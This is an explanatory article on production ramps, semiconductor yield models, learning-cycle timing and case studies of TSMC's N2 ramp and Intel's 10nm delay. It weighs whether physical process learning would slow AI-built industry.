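# Manufacturing scale-up, yield ramps and tacit process knowledge: how far they limit AI-built industry

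## What a production ramp is and the argument built on it

A production ramp is the period in which a new production line goes from first output to its planned volume, yield and cost. Yield is the share of units started that pass final test. Cars, disk drives, drugs and microchips all go through a ramp. At first, the line tends to turn out few units, many of them faulty. Colledani and colleagues put the typical ramp for a new car model at 20 to 30 weeks.

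Firms rarely have time to avoid this by studying a process until they fully understand it before opening the factory. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, observed that the window for selling many high-tech products had shrunk to less than a year. Managers therefore start full-scale production while they still understand the process poorly, and much of the learning happens on the factory floor.

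The length of ramps matters to a dispute about how fast AI could build industry. A superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost all cognitive work, could presumably design new products and factories very fast. Some writers think those factories would still need years before they made the products reliably and in large numbers, because of the way ramps work.

### From prototype to steady volume

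Shedletsky's *Hardware engineers speak in code* describes the series of builds that a small waterproof device with a glass cover, such as a smartwatch, goes through. It draws on Shedletsky's years as a product design engineer and nearly a hundred interviews with other engineers. The quantities are rules of thumb for consumer electronics, and Shedletsky's company sells inspection tools to manufacturers, but the account is first-hand and unusually frank about what goes wrong.

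The team first builds ten or fewer prototypes, and often none of them is a complete watch. One may have the right shape but no electronics. Engineers might glue cover glass to dummy housings with different adhesives and drop them, or test five button seal designs for leaks. They learn whether the concept can work, but much less about how it will behave in production, because the parts are stand-ins that someone may have filed by hand to fit.

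The next step is an engineering validation build of 100 to 1,000 units. It is the first build to combine the intended look and function in one object, using the materials and manufacturing methods planned for production. Up to about 40% of the units may fail. The team uses the failures to choose one design and list its faults. It usually also discovers that gluing, hand-soldering and sealing are harder to control than expected.

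The design validation build, of 300 to 2,000 units, uses parts made with the durable tooling that will serve mass production, so the team can now measure the chosen design's yield with those parts. The glue often still causes problems, and engineers test other glues and curing settings. The yield for appearance alone may be zero, mostly because suppliers are still shipping scratched parts.

The line runs at its intended speed only in the production validation build, of 1,000 to 20,000 units, and the company means to sell every unit that passes. This build tests the line more than the watch, showing how well trained the operators are and whether yield holds at that speed. If the standard for appearance is high, engineers may knowingly run hundreds or thousands of units through a line that yields no passing units, to find where each scratch occurs. Shedletsky says this can take weeks.

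Other industries do this work on a pilot line, a small production line that stands in for the eventual factory. Under the US Department of Defense's ten-level manufacturing readiness scale, a supplier must have its processes proven and under control on a pilot line before it may begin low-rate production. The purpose of testing also changes at this stage. In the US Department of Energy's *Sustaining Quality and Warranty* (2021), a training module on preparing for the ramp, engineers find design weaknesses by stressing the earlier builds until they break. From the pilot build onward, the units go to customers, so the tests must identify the bad units without damaging the good ones.

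The company then begins the ramp itself, adding parallel assembly lines and qualifying more tools and suppliers. Each new line, tool or supplier may differ slightly from the one that already worked. Parts can shift in size when a supplier changes a setting or takes a tool down for maintenance. Quality also tends to slip when the engineers move on to the next product. The ramp ends in steady full-rate production. MITRE (2025), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, describes this as the state in which the product meets all its performance, quality and reliability requirements and the few remaining design changes concern quality and cost.

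Terwiesch and Xu explain why a process that worked in the laboratory needs so much relearning in the factory. They distinguish the process recipe, which is the written specification of how each step should run, from the way the steps actually run at volume. Highly trained people write the recipe while making small batches on very good equipment. The factory then has to make large quantities with an ordinary workforce and machines that often cannot hold the recipe's tolerances. In chemistry, for example, making 10 kilograms of a substance instead of 10 grams takes more than multiplying everything by a thousand. For Terwiesch and Xu, learning during a ramp means closing the gap between recipe and practice, which raises yield.

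Improvements made in the middle of a ramp can slow it down. Even a slight change to a complex process may make millions of dollars' worth of earlier learning irrelevant, because people worked out their routines for the old version. From about 1991, Intel responded with a policy called "copy exactly". It froze the process during the ramp and equipped the new factory with the same machines it had used in development, even when newer ones were on sale. In Terwiesch and Xu's mathematical model, it is best to delay changes in this way when initial knowledge is low, the product's life is short and learning is difficult, sometimes even if the changes themselves cost nothing. This is a problem for any designer, human or AI, who produces improvements very quickly.

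### Yield, reliability and the learning cycle

In chipmaking, yield is the share of working dies on a wafer. A wafer is the silicon disc that a factory processes, and a die is one chip cut from it. Chip makers usually track yield through defect density, the average number of defects that ruin a chip per square centimetre of wafer. Yield should rise between the first design and volume production, though not always to 100%. *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* (2021) points out that at nanometre scale some losses come from unavoidable randomness, such as the exact placement of the impurity atoms that give silicon its electrical properties.

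Low yield raises the cost of each good unit. If processing one unit costs $100 and half the units fail, each good unit costs $200. In *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes*, which takes its examples from hard disk drives, Bohn and Terwiesch find that low yields can double costs or worse. They add that the loss during a ramp is larger than the added cost, because capacity is scarce and each scrapped unit is also a lost sale.

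Yield does not measure reliability, which Adams, in the NASA guide *Reliability*, defines as the probability that an item performs its intended function without failure for a given time under given conditions. Adams insists that a statement of reliability is incomplete if any of those parts is missing. A watch seal that holds on the test bench but leaks eight months later does not affect yield. Factory tests catch low yield, which wastes material and machine time, but they miss poor reliability, which the maker learns about from customers.

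Factories try to catch such failures early. In accelerated life testing, engineers run units at excessive temperature, voltage or vibration and extrapolate the results to normal use. This is quick, but it is reliable only if the stress causes the same failures as normal use. The Department of Energy's module also describes stress screening of finished products, and an ongoing test in which staff pick a set number of units at random each day and subject them to damaging conditions. Neither replaces the other kinds of test. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) separates three questions about a new chip: whether the design works, whether each manufactured copy is free of defects, and whether the chip survives long operation under stress. Good evidence on one question does not settle the others.

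How fast a factory can learn depends on its cycle time, the time a unit takes to pass through the whole process. Cycle time differs from throughput, which *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) defines as the rate of production over a given period. A chip factory can finish wafers every hour even though each one started three months earlier. Wang cites industry figures from 2021 for cycle time, roughly 12 weeks on average for wafer fabrication and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

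A learning cycle is one round of changing the process, running it, measuring the result and deciding what to change next. When the result shows only in finished units, a learning cycle cannot be shorter than the cycle time. A factory can complete about four successive learning cycles a year if the cycle time is 12 weeks, and between two and three if it is 20 weeks. Higher throughput does not raise that number, but it lets the factory run more variants side by side and so learn more from each cycle. However, experiments take up machines that could be making goods for sale, at a time when the new product sells for its highest price. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* treats this conflict between experiments and production as the central trade-off of the ramp, and its model weighs the sales lost to an experiment against the greater value of learning early.

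### Why long processes are unforgiving

Suppose a process has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a failure at any step ruins the unit. If the steps fail independently, the yield is *p*ⁿ. With 1,000 steps that each succeed 99.9% of the time, the yield is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.99% per step, it is about 90%. At 99%, about one unit in 23,000 survives.

Real steps are not independent, and most neither succeed perfectly nor ruin the unit, so these figures are only a guide. But they show why a few prototypes reveal little about individual steps. If a team built ten units using the process with 99.9% steps, about six would fail, so the team would know that something was wrong. But there would be only about ten faults spread over a thousand steps, and nearly every step would look flawless. It would take thousands of units to tell, by counting failures, whether a particular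 step fails once in 1,000 times or once in 10,000. Engineers can do better by measuring the result of the step directly, such as the thickness of a film, provided they already know which quantity matters.

### The argument about superintelligence

A new factory lacks two kinds of information. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and may be unable to put into words, such as an operator's feel for when a glue is about to set. Unknown process behaviour is anything about the process that nobody knows yet and that people can discover only by running it or a close physical test. An AI might learn tacit knowledge by watching operators, but it can't learn unknown process behaviour that way because no operator knows it yet.

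The argument that ramps would hold back even a superintelligence runs as follows:

1. Reliable production of something new needs information that is in no existing record.
2. Some of that information comes only from physical runs of the process.
3. Physical runs take time that thinking, however fast or good, cannot remove.
4. Therefore even a superintelligence could not build new industry quickly.

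The best-known statement of the core idea is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He lists the speed of the outside world and the need for data among the things that limit intelligence. Experiments on hardware and materials take a certain amount of time and many must be done in sequence, so a major project may have an "irreducible minimum" duration. But Amodei does not draw the strong conclusion in step 4, and he expects intelligence to find ways around many such limits over time.

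*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States, comes closer to drawing it. (AGI is AI able to do the cognitive work that humans can do, at competitive cost.) The essay estimates that AI doing all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of chip production from 7% a year to about 8.4–9.1% over the next two to three years, even with humanoid robots. The essay is more useful as testimony about factory work than as a forecast. The engineer calls the estimate ultimately a guess, an AI model did much of the research and writing, and the essay puts production of the most advanced lithography machines at about 65 a quarter in one place and about 65 a year in another.

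On the other side, *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop things like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI says almost nobody has worked out how hard such technologies would be to build. The same disagreement affects forecasts of an industrial explosion, which Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes as robot factories building more and better robot factories.

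Different evidence bears on each step. The claim that records are incomplete can be checked against cases where a firm or worker had the full documentation and still could not make the product. Experiments on how skill passes between people are also relevant. *Tacit knowledge transfer and spillover learning in ramp-ups* (2019) tests in a laboratory how observation and imitation carry learning from one ramp to the next.

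Finding out whether some of the missing information comes only from physical runs means looking at the histories of actual ramps and asking, for each fault, whether a better analyst could have predicted it from known physics or from data the company already held. In the Samsung engineer's experience, a changed setting at step 50 can cause defects at step 350, and some failures appear only at around a thousand wafers a day. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down* gives a standard reply, that theory can partly substitute for experiment and that people often learn far less from an experiment than they could. Tests of how well simulations predict real processes would help decide between these two views.

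Measured cycle times and past attempts to shorten them help test the claim that thinking cannot remove the time production takes. Wang notes that NVIDIA, TSMC and Synopsys reported a 40- to 60-fold acceleration in some of the computing behind lithography masks, the patterned plates used to print circuits, but wafer production did not speed up comparably. If each stage of a project takes a share *w* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, the new duration as a fraction of the original is the sum of *w*/*s* across the stages, plus any added overhead. In one of Wang's scenarios, chip design becomes four times faster, verification twice as fast, and fabrication and assembly only 3% faster, so the whole project takes 32% less time. Wang invented the shares for illustration and gave fabrication and assembly 20%. If that stage did not speed up and every other stage took no time, the project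 would be only five times faster.

The conclusion also depends on how many full learning cycles have to happen one after another, which none of the premises specifies. Multiplying that number by the length of a cycle gives the shortest possible ramp. With 12-week cycles, two in sequence take less than six months and ten take more than two years. Studies of how output and experience reduce cost provide evidence about the number, as do cases in which better designers needed fewer trials. What counts as "quickly" depends on the forecast in question. A two-year delay would matter a great deal to a forecast of nanotechnology within a year or two, but hardly at all to one about the middle of the century.

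## How a chip factory raises its yield

A chip factory is the easiest place to study how many learning cycles a new process needs and how long each takes. Engineers test every die, so they know exactly how many fail. Since the 1960s they have also used mathematical models that relate those failures to the condition of the factory.

### Where the losses come from

In *Control of Manufacturing Processes*, the MIT lecturer Boning (2008) followed 100 chips through one production process, and about 30 reached a customer. Of the rest, some would not power up, some had more faulty memory cells than the chip's spare cells could replace, and some worked but ran too slowly. The 30 good chips fell into three speed grades, and the maker might earn almost nothing on the slowest.

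Many of these losses come from random particles. A speck of dust that lands between two wires can join them, and one that lands on a wire can break it. The same speck does no harm on an empty part of the chip. Engineers therefore distinguish particles from defects, which are flaws that stop something working, and they call the part of the chip where a speck would cause a defect its critical area. Boning's lecture slides, *Yield Modeling* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2008), show that specks about as wide as the chip's smallest features reduce yield the most. Smaller specks rarely bridge a gap, and much larger ones are uncommon.

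Systematic losses recur on die after die. In Boning's example, one layer is slightly misaligned with the layer beneath it, which can damage a great many components at once. Other systematic losses come from an interaction between a chip's layout and the factory's process. A certain arrangement of closely spaced shapes may print badly under one factory's settings, so every chip containing it tends to fail at that spot, though another factory might print the same shapes well.

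A chip can also fail without any visible flaw, because an electrical value has drifted out of range. Engineers call these parametric losses, and the kind of drift helps them find the cause. If signals are slow because the wiring has too much resistance, the fault probably lies in the steps that make the metal layers. If the transistors are weak, their insulating layer may be too thick.

Sometimes a single machine or batch goes wrong, as when a chamber starts to shed particles or a technician loads the wrong chemical. Wafers usually travel in lots of about 25, so one fault can ruin a whole lot, or several, before anyone notices. Such faults can happen in a mature factory as well as a new one, and the main defence is to detect them quickly.

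Engineers can learn little from a single yield figure about what to fix, because different kinds of loss need different remedies. In the MIT slides, total yield is the yield left after random defects multiplied by *Y*₀, a separate factor for losses that affect whole wafers. If misaligned layers ruin half the dies, *Y*₀ is 0.5, and yield cannot exceed 50% even if the factory eliminates every random defect.

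### Predicting yield from defect density

The simplest model of random defects needs only the area of the die, *A*, and the defect density, *D*₀. Their product is the average number of fatal defects per die. If defects fall independently of one another, the number on any one die follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare and unrelated events. The share of dies with no defects is then

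*Y* = exp(−*A* × *D*₀)

Cutting defects from 0.5 to 0.1 per square centimetre raises the yield of a 1 cm² die from 61% to 90%, and that of a large 8 cm² AI chip from 2% to 45%. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 65 of the large dies, so the number of good ones rises from about one per wafer to about 29. The same improvement raises the output of small dies by only half.

Many experts find the Poisson model too pessimistic, according to *Test Yield Models*, because real defects tend to cluster, as can happen when a machine spatters particles in one direction. One fatal defect is enough to ruin a die, so clustered defects ruin fewer dies than the same number spread out, because many of them land on dies that are already ruined. UMBC's course slides, *Design Verification & Testing*, give an example with 22 dies, of which 12 work if the defects are spread out and 17 work if they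 cluster.

Murphy's model, from 1964, handles this by letting the defect density vary. It takes the Poisson yield at each density and averages the results according to how common each density is. If the densities follow a triangular distribution centred on *D*₀, the average is

*Y* = [(1 − exp(−*A* × *D*₀)) / (*A* × *D*₀)]²

The negative binomial model adds a clustering parameter, α, which engineers can adjust to fit their data:

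*Y* = (1 + *A* × *D*₀ / α)^(−α)

A low α means strong clustering. As α grows, the formula approaches the Poisson model, and *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* treats clustering as absent once α exceeds 4 or 5. The MIT slides give an α of 1.5 to 2 as typical for memory and microprocessors. Semiconductor Digest reported that the US chip industry adopted the formula in its 1997 roadmap, and in 2008 Boning thought it was the dominant yield model.

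| Die area | *D*₀ (per cm²) | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 0.5 | 61% | 62% | 64% |
| 1 cm² | 0.1 | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| 8 cm² | 0.5 | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| 8 cm² | 0.1 | 45% | 47% | 51% |

The choice of model hardly affects the predicted yield for a small die, but it changes the prediction sixfold for a large die early in a ramp. It also matters when engineers use the formulas in reverse to work out defect density from a measured yield. If 2% of 8 cm² dies work, the Poisson model implies about 0.5 defects per square centimetre and the negative binomial model about 1.5. A published defect density is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also states its model.

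None of the models explains why defects occur. Engineers fit *D*₀ and α to results from their own factory, and α can differ between a memory chip and a processor made on the same line. Even someone who knows the formulas has to run wafers to learn the defect density of a new process.

Real AI chips have higher yields than the table suggests, because the table counts only flawless dies. Designers include spare memory cells, and makers can sell a chip with a few faulty processor cores switched off. A better designer can therefore reduce the factory learning a product needs by making the chip tolerate some defects that the factory has not yet learned to remove.

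### One round of learning

Suppose a factory is increasing production of a large AI chip and too few dies work. Inspection machines photograph wafers at chosen points along the production line and compare dies that should look identical. They find an unusual number of marks on the third layer of wiring. These marks may explain the failures, but many of them could be harmless.

When the wafers come off the line, a tester touches fine probes to each die to see whether it works. Engineers plot the failures on a map of the wafer. Failures around the rim would suggest that a machine treats the edge differently from the middle, and failures in the same corner of every die would suggest a layout problem. Here, the failed dies are mostly the ones with marks on the third layer.

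Failure analysts then take a few dead dies and use electrical measurements to narrow the fault in each to a small region. They strip away the layers above it and look at it under an electron microscope. They find slivers of metal joining neighbouring wires. The polishing step, which should remove surplus metal, has evidently left some behind.

A new process has many such problems at once, so engineers rank them. The MIT slides describe a table of partial yields, which shows how much yield each block of the chip loses to each layer. Partial yields multiply, so if the third layer alone would limit yield to 70% and another layer alone to 95%, completely fixing the third layer raises total output by 43%, and fixing the other raises it by about 5%. Engineers can't identify the cause of every loss. Boning's breakdown of failed memories includes causes that nobody could observe.

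To test a remedy, the engineers split a 25-wafer lot. Twelve wafers get the usual polishing time and 13 get ten seconds more. All 25 go through the other steps together, so a difference in yield probably comes from the polishing, although chance variation can hide a small gain. If the longer time works, the engineers change the recipe. They then confirm the result on more lots and other machines, and check that the change has done no harm elsewhere, for example by leaving the wires too thin.

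If polishing comes halfway through a 120-day process and only the final test shows the effect, the split lot takes 60 days to produce a result and the confirming lots take another 60. A superintelligent engineer might diagnose the fault much sooner and choose the right polishing time at the first attempt, but the wafers would still need 60 days to finish. An engineer who was confident enough could skip the split lot and change the polishing time for every wafer at once. The right choice would save two months, but a mistake could spoil a lot of production.

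Factories work on many faults at once, with different teams running different experiments. Learning cycles have to follow one another mainly when one fault hides another. For example, Boning notes that engineers cannot test the memory on a chip that will not power up. Early in a ramp, when few dies work, several faults may be hidden this way, and nobody knows how many until the first ones are fixed. This makes it hard to predict how many successive learning cycles a process will need.

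### Test structures and short loops

Process engineers try to find defects before the chips are finished. One method is to add test structures to the wafer, which are simple patterns used only for measurement. Two interlocking metal combs that should never touch reveal shorts, and a long, winding wire reveals breaks. If engineers make combs with different gaps, they can also estimate the sizes of the particles causing the shorts, because a small particle bridges only the narrow gaps.

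Test structures are especially useful for very rare failures. A chip may contain a billion vias, the tiny vertical connections between layers of wiring. If each via fails with probability *p* and the chip needs all *n* of them, the yield is about exp(−*np*). With an average of three failures per chip, only 5% of chips have none. For a 90% yield with a billion vias, no more than about one via in ten billion can fail. Engineers can string vias together in long chains on a test chip and check a whole chain with one measurement. A hundred test chips with 100 million vias each contain ten billion vias, enough to produce about one failure at the target rate. Even with test structures, confirming a failure rate this low takes a fair number of wafers.

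Manufacturers start making test chips years before they make products. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, expects to begin volume production of its A14 process in 2028. At TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei already reported a yield close to 90% for a 256-megabit memory array on an A14 test chip. The same process would yield far fewer working products, because a large chip has more area in which a defect can occur. The array probably covers less than a tenth of a square centimetre, so an 8 cm² chip has at least 80 times the area. If defects were equally likely per unit of area, the chip's yield would be at most about 0.9⁸⁰, or 0.02%. This estimate is too low, because memory is denser than most of a chip and therefore easier to damage, but it shows how much learning can remain after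 a good test result.

A second method is the short loop, in which engineers run only part of the process. To study the polishing problem, they could build the third wiring layer on blank wafers and measure the combs straight away. If the loop contained a twentieth of the process and moved at the usual pace, it would take six days instead of 120. The team could try twenty polishing settings one after another in the time one full pass takes.

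Short loops weaken the argument that physical runs must hold back a superintelligence. An experiment takes only as long as the steps that affect its result, which may be a small part of the whole process. But it is hard to know which steps those are. A real wafer, unlike a blank one, has an uneven surface from earlier layers, which changes how it polishes. In the Samsung engineer's example, a setting at step 50 causes defects at step 350, so a loop that ended at step 60 would miss them. Engineers therefore use short loops to choose between candidate settings and full passes to find out what the loops missed. A designer who understood better than people do which steps affect one another could rely on loops more often, saving calendar time as well as thinking time.

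### Why a full pass takes about 120 days

Leading processes such as TSMC's N3 and Intel's 18A take around 120 days to turn a bare wafer into a finished one, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Panther stalks*. One reason is the number of steps, which Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* puts at about 5,000. That averages about 35 minutes per step, including transport and waiting.

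Wafers spend much of that time waiting. The 25 wafers in a lot arrive together at a lithography machine, which projects the circuit pattern onto one wafer at a time. If each wafer takes a minute, it spends one minute in the machine and 24 waiting for the rest of the lot. Atsuyoshi Koike of the Japanese chip maker Rapidus believes that factories could cut cycle times significantly by handling wafers one at a time at every step, although they would use the machines less efficiently. TSMC does not seem to plan this.

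The 120 days are therefore partly an economic choice. Machines are expensive, so factories keep them busy, which makes wafers wait in queues. An AI that valued fast learning more than output could move its experimental wafers to the front of every queue, as factories already do with urgent lots, or run the whole line with spare capacity. Some delay would remain because films take time to grow and furnaces take time to heat and cool. But treating 120 days as the minimum for a learning cycle overstates how much of the delay is physical.

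Current AI has had a smaller effect. TSMC uses it to schedule machines and to decide when to clean their chambers. The company also reports that using AI to compare machine settings has cut the time needed to approve new machines for volume production by more than 20%. This brings new capacity into use sooner but does not change the wafers' long route through the factory.

A wafer takes four months to make, but companies can report yield progress every month because they track the line's current defect density. Intel, for example, said its 18A yield was improving by 7% a month. According to Tom's Hardware, a fix to an etching or lithography step changes the defect density immediately. Engineers then put the new figure into a yield model to calculate the expected yield of wafers that have just been started.

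Such an estimate covers only the faults that engineers already know how to measure. If a change removes particles but also weakens some transistors, the estimated yield may rise while the real yield falls, and engineers may not find out until the final test. By then, many wafers are at risk. Tom's Hardware estimates that TSMC will be starting about 90,000 wafers a month on its N2 process by the end of 2026. If each wafer takes four months to process, about 360,000 unfinished wafers would be in its factories at any moment.

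The Poisson model also helps explain why yield usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Suppose *D*₀ starts at 0.5 and falls by 10% every month. The yield of an 8 cm² die rises from 2% to 12% in the first six months, then reaches 32% after a year, 55% after 18 months, 73% after two years and 84% after 30 months. Its growth speeds up and then slows, even though the factory improves at a constant rate. A 1 cm² die on the same line starts at 61%, already past the steep part of the curve. A monthly gain in yield is therefore a poor measure of how fast a factory is learning unless the die size is known.

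### TSMC's N2 ramp

N2 is TSMC's first process with nanosheet transistors, in which the electrode that switches the current surrounds thin sheets of silicon. The earlier N7, N5 and N3 processes used upright fins. The new structure could easily have brought new faults and a slower ramp.

In April 2025, TSMC showed how defect density had fallen for its N7, N5 and N3 processes, from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after it. N2 was then two quarters away from mass production, and TSMC said its defect density was lower than that of the other three at the same stage. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* repeats this claim but also describes the N2 curve as starting above N5's and then falling steeply, much like N3's. It describes N5 as improving fastest early on and N7 as improving more gradually. TSMC published only relative curves, so outsiders cannot calculate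 yields from them.

TechNode reported from a talk by Cliff Hou, a senior vice president at TSMC, that N2 entered mass production in the fourth quarter of 2025 with a better yield learning curve than N3. *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology* (Nenni, 2026) gives a similar account of the talk. Both reports rely on claims by TSMC, which sells the process, and neither gives a yield figure. Still, it seems safe to conclude that the new transistor caused no major setback, because TSMC then expanded production very quickly.

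Chip makers rarely ramp a new process at even three facilities at once, but TSMC planned to ramp N2 at five in its first year. Three were ramping by the middle of 2026, two in Hsinchu near the company's research centre and one in Kaohsiung. Two more in Kaohsiung were due to follow in the second half of the year. TSMC expected N2's first-year output to be 45% higher than N3's. In August, TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) gave a slightly higher estimate of the coming capacity than Tom's Hardware.

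Even for TSMC, the most experienced company in the business, a ramp that is going well noticeably lowers its profit margin. N2's share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 3% in the second quarter of 2026 to 8% in the third, according to 蘇元和's *台積財報速評* (2026), published by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Over the same period, gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 67.7% to 66.4%. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall to the growth in N2 shipments. TSMC had warned in July that the ramp would take 3 to 4 percentage points off its margin in the second half of the year, before savings elsewhere.

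Ramping up production in several places at once may also help TSMC learn. Each facility collects data on its machines and defects, and the company runs the facilities through a shared control system, so engineers can apply a fix from one facility to the others.

TSMC says that production volume and product variety do the most to speed up the fall in defect density. Variety matters because each design contains different arrangements of shapes, and some faults appear only with certain arrangements. Sherri Wang of DIGITIMES (2026) reports in *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* that by July 2026 customers had sent in four times as many finished designs for N2, the 2nm process, as they had for the 3nm process at the same stage. If TSMC is right about the causes, a newcomer with brilliant analysts but few wafers and only one product would be at a serious disadvantage.

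### What an experienced learner carries over

Some knowledge carries over easily from one process to the next. N3 uses 85–90% of the machines that N5 used, so engineers already knew much of the equipment. Much knowledge is also written down. TSMC employees registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, according to the company's annual report for 2025. The count doesn't show how many of them matter or whether an outsider could apply them, but it suggests that an AI with access to the company's files would start with far more than textbook knowledge.

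Engineers also carry over their methods, such as where to inspect, which test structures to build and how to trace a pattern of failures to a machine. They can even predict roughly how fast they will eliminate defects before they know what causes most of them. Boning describes factories that forecast next year's defect density from past trends.

Engineers have to learn the faults of each new process afresh. TSMC allows years for this, and the work begins before the production ramp that customers see. In 2025, its N2 engineers moved from establishing a stable version of the process to raising its yield. That same year, its A14 engineers were already working on yield, three years before planned volume production.

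Wei told investors that it now takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, build the capacity and ramp it up, and that "there are no shortcuts". He repeated the point when an analyst asked about competitors, whom he had an interest in discouraging. The figure also includes research and construction, which AI might speed up in other ways, so it is not the length of the ramp alone.

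N2's defect density fell about as fast as that of earlier processes, or faster, even though its transistors are harder to make. Perhaps experience let TSMC's engineers solve harder problems with fewer trials, or perhaps they had more wafers and designs to learn from. The published curves don't show which, because TSMC's experience and volume grew together. TSMC has still needed several quarters of production to bring down the defect density of each new process, partly because it keeps moving to harder ones. An AI that only needed more chips could avoid much of this learning by building more factories for an older process.

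## Intel's 10nm delay and its later processes

Intel's 10nm process reached volume production about three years late, which shows that experience does not guarantee a smooth ramp. From 1999 to 2011, the company had begun production on a new process node, or generation of chip-making technology, every two years, and it had its own "copy exactly" method for moving a process into the factory. TSMC reached a similar transistor density sooner by an easier route, and comparing the two companies helps to separate bad planning from problems nobody could have foreseen.

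### From a 2016 target to production in 2019

Intel originally planned to ship its first 10nm processors in the second half of 2016, according to *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018). In July 2015, chief executive Brian Krzanich moved the date to the second half of 2017, by which he meant shipping millions of units, not samples or small batches (Intel, *Q2 FY2015 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2015). He attributed the delay to the growing number of steps needed to print the circuits and to changes in materials. He also said that the two previous nodes had each taken about two and a half years, and that he wanted a date customers could rely on.

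Intel missed that date as well. It demonstrated a computer with a 10nm chip, called Cannon Lake, in January 2017 and promised to release the chip that year. In January 2018, it said it had started shipping Cannon Lake in small volumes. Shilov later learned that these were two-core chips, some without graphics, but Intel would not say who was buying them. In *When is Intel's 10nm process scheduled for* (2018), SemiAccurate asked when 10nm would become more than a publicity stunt. The chips showed that the process could produce a working processor, but Krzanich had set a much higher standard in 2015.

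In its results for the first quarter of 2018, Intel (2018) moved volume production of 10nm chips to 2019. Krzanich told analysts that yields were rising more slowly than expected. He said Intel understood the problems and had worked out improvements, but needed time to introduce and qualify them. In July, after Krzanich had left the company, another executive, Venkata Renduchintala, said that computers with 10nm chips would be in shops for the 2019 holiday season. In April 2019, Intel (2019) reported that it was ramping 10nm.

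If Krzanich was right that Intel understood the faults in April 2018, faster diagnosis after that would have saved little time. The remaining 19 months or so allowed almost five successive passes through a 120-day process. But he may have been too confident, since one fault can hide another.

### What was new in the process

Intel aimed to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into a given area at 10nm as at 14nm. Chip makers usually aim to double density with each node. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* (2018) explains that Intel was trying to make up for the longer gaps between its nodes by increasing density more with each one. Its 14nm process had already increased density 2.5-fold, but took three years to arrive instead of two.

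The first difficulty was printing lines so close together. Chip makers were using light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which is too long to print such lines in one exposure. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer patterns, but Intel did not expect the machines to be ready in time, so it relied on self-aligned quadruple patterning. In this method, engineers print a row of widely spaced ridges, coat the sides of each ridge with a thin film, then remove the ridge, which leaves two thin walls. They repeat the coating and removal on those walls, so each printed ridge becomes four lines.

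According to *IEDM 2017* (James, 2017), this takes four more steps than the double version Intel already used. Intel applied it to the transistor fins and the two lowest layers of wiring, where the lines are 34 to 40 nanometres apart from centre to centre. If the film is slightly too thick, some gaps between the lines end up too narrow and others too wide. Each extra step also adds a chance of particles landing on the wafer. Krzanich said some features needed as many as six exposures, and engineers have to align each exposure with the ones before it.

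Intel also moved the electrical contact for the gate, the electrode that switches a transistor on and off. Chip makers had always placed this contact where the gate extends beyond the working part of the transistor. Intel put it directly over the working part, which made each standard block of transistors about 10% smaller, according to WikiChip Fuse. This put the gate contact very close to the transistor's other contacts, and touching one of them would cause a short circuit.

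To prevent this, Intel covered the gate with silicon nitride and the neighbouring contacts with silicon carbide. It then used two etching steps, each of which had to remove one material and leave the other intact. James points out that this requires excellent selectivity. Etching into the wrong cover can cause a short, while stopping too early leaves the gate unconnected. A chip has billions of transistors, so even a tiny failure rate would ruin most dies.

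Finally, Intel replaced copper with cobalt in the two lowest wiring layers. It claimed that cobalt halved the electrical resistance of these very thin wires and made them five to ten times better at withstanding electromigration, in which the current gradually pushes metal atoms out of place until a wire fails. But Intel's long experience with copper was less useful for filling narrow trenches with cobalt, where a small gap could break a wire, and for polishing the cobalt flat.

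These changes affected the same few layers, so problems with one could easily worsen problems with another. Uneven line spacing leaves less room for a contact, and a contact over the gate has little room to begin with. Different faults could also look alike. A gap in the cobalt and a gate cover that the etch failed to open would both show up as a broken connection, so engineers would have to cut up dies to tell them apart.

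If four new parts of the process would each limit yield to 60% on their own, together they would limit it to 0.6⁴, or 13%. A team that completely fixed one of them would raise yield only to 22%, and might doubt that it had worked on the right problem. Intel also couldn't easily drop a troublesome part, because it needed the combined savings to reach its density target.

### What Intel admitted and what outsiders inferred

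DVHardware reported in 2018 that Krzanich told analysts the yield problems came from the number of layers that needed multiple patterning and from the lack of EUV. He denied that the designs were at fault, since Intel was already shipping working chips.

Renduchintala admitted more in July. In remarks quoted in Nenni's *Interesting notes from the Intel Q2 2018 Call*, he called the density target very aggressive and said the challenge was delivering all the "revolutionary modules" it required. He came close to admitting that Intel had attempted too much at once. Neither man singled out the cobalt or the new gate contact in those remarks.

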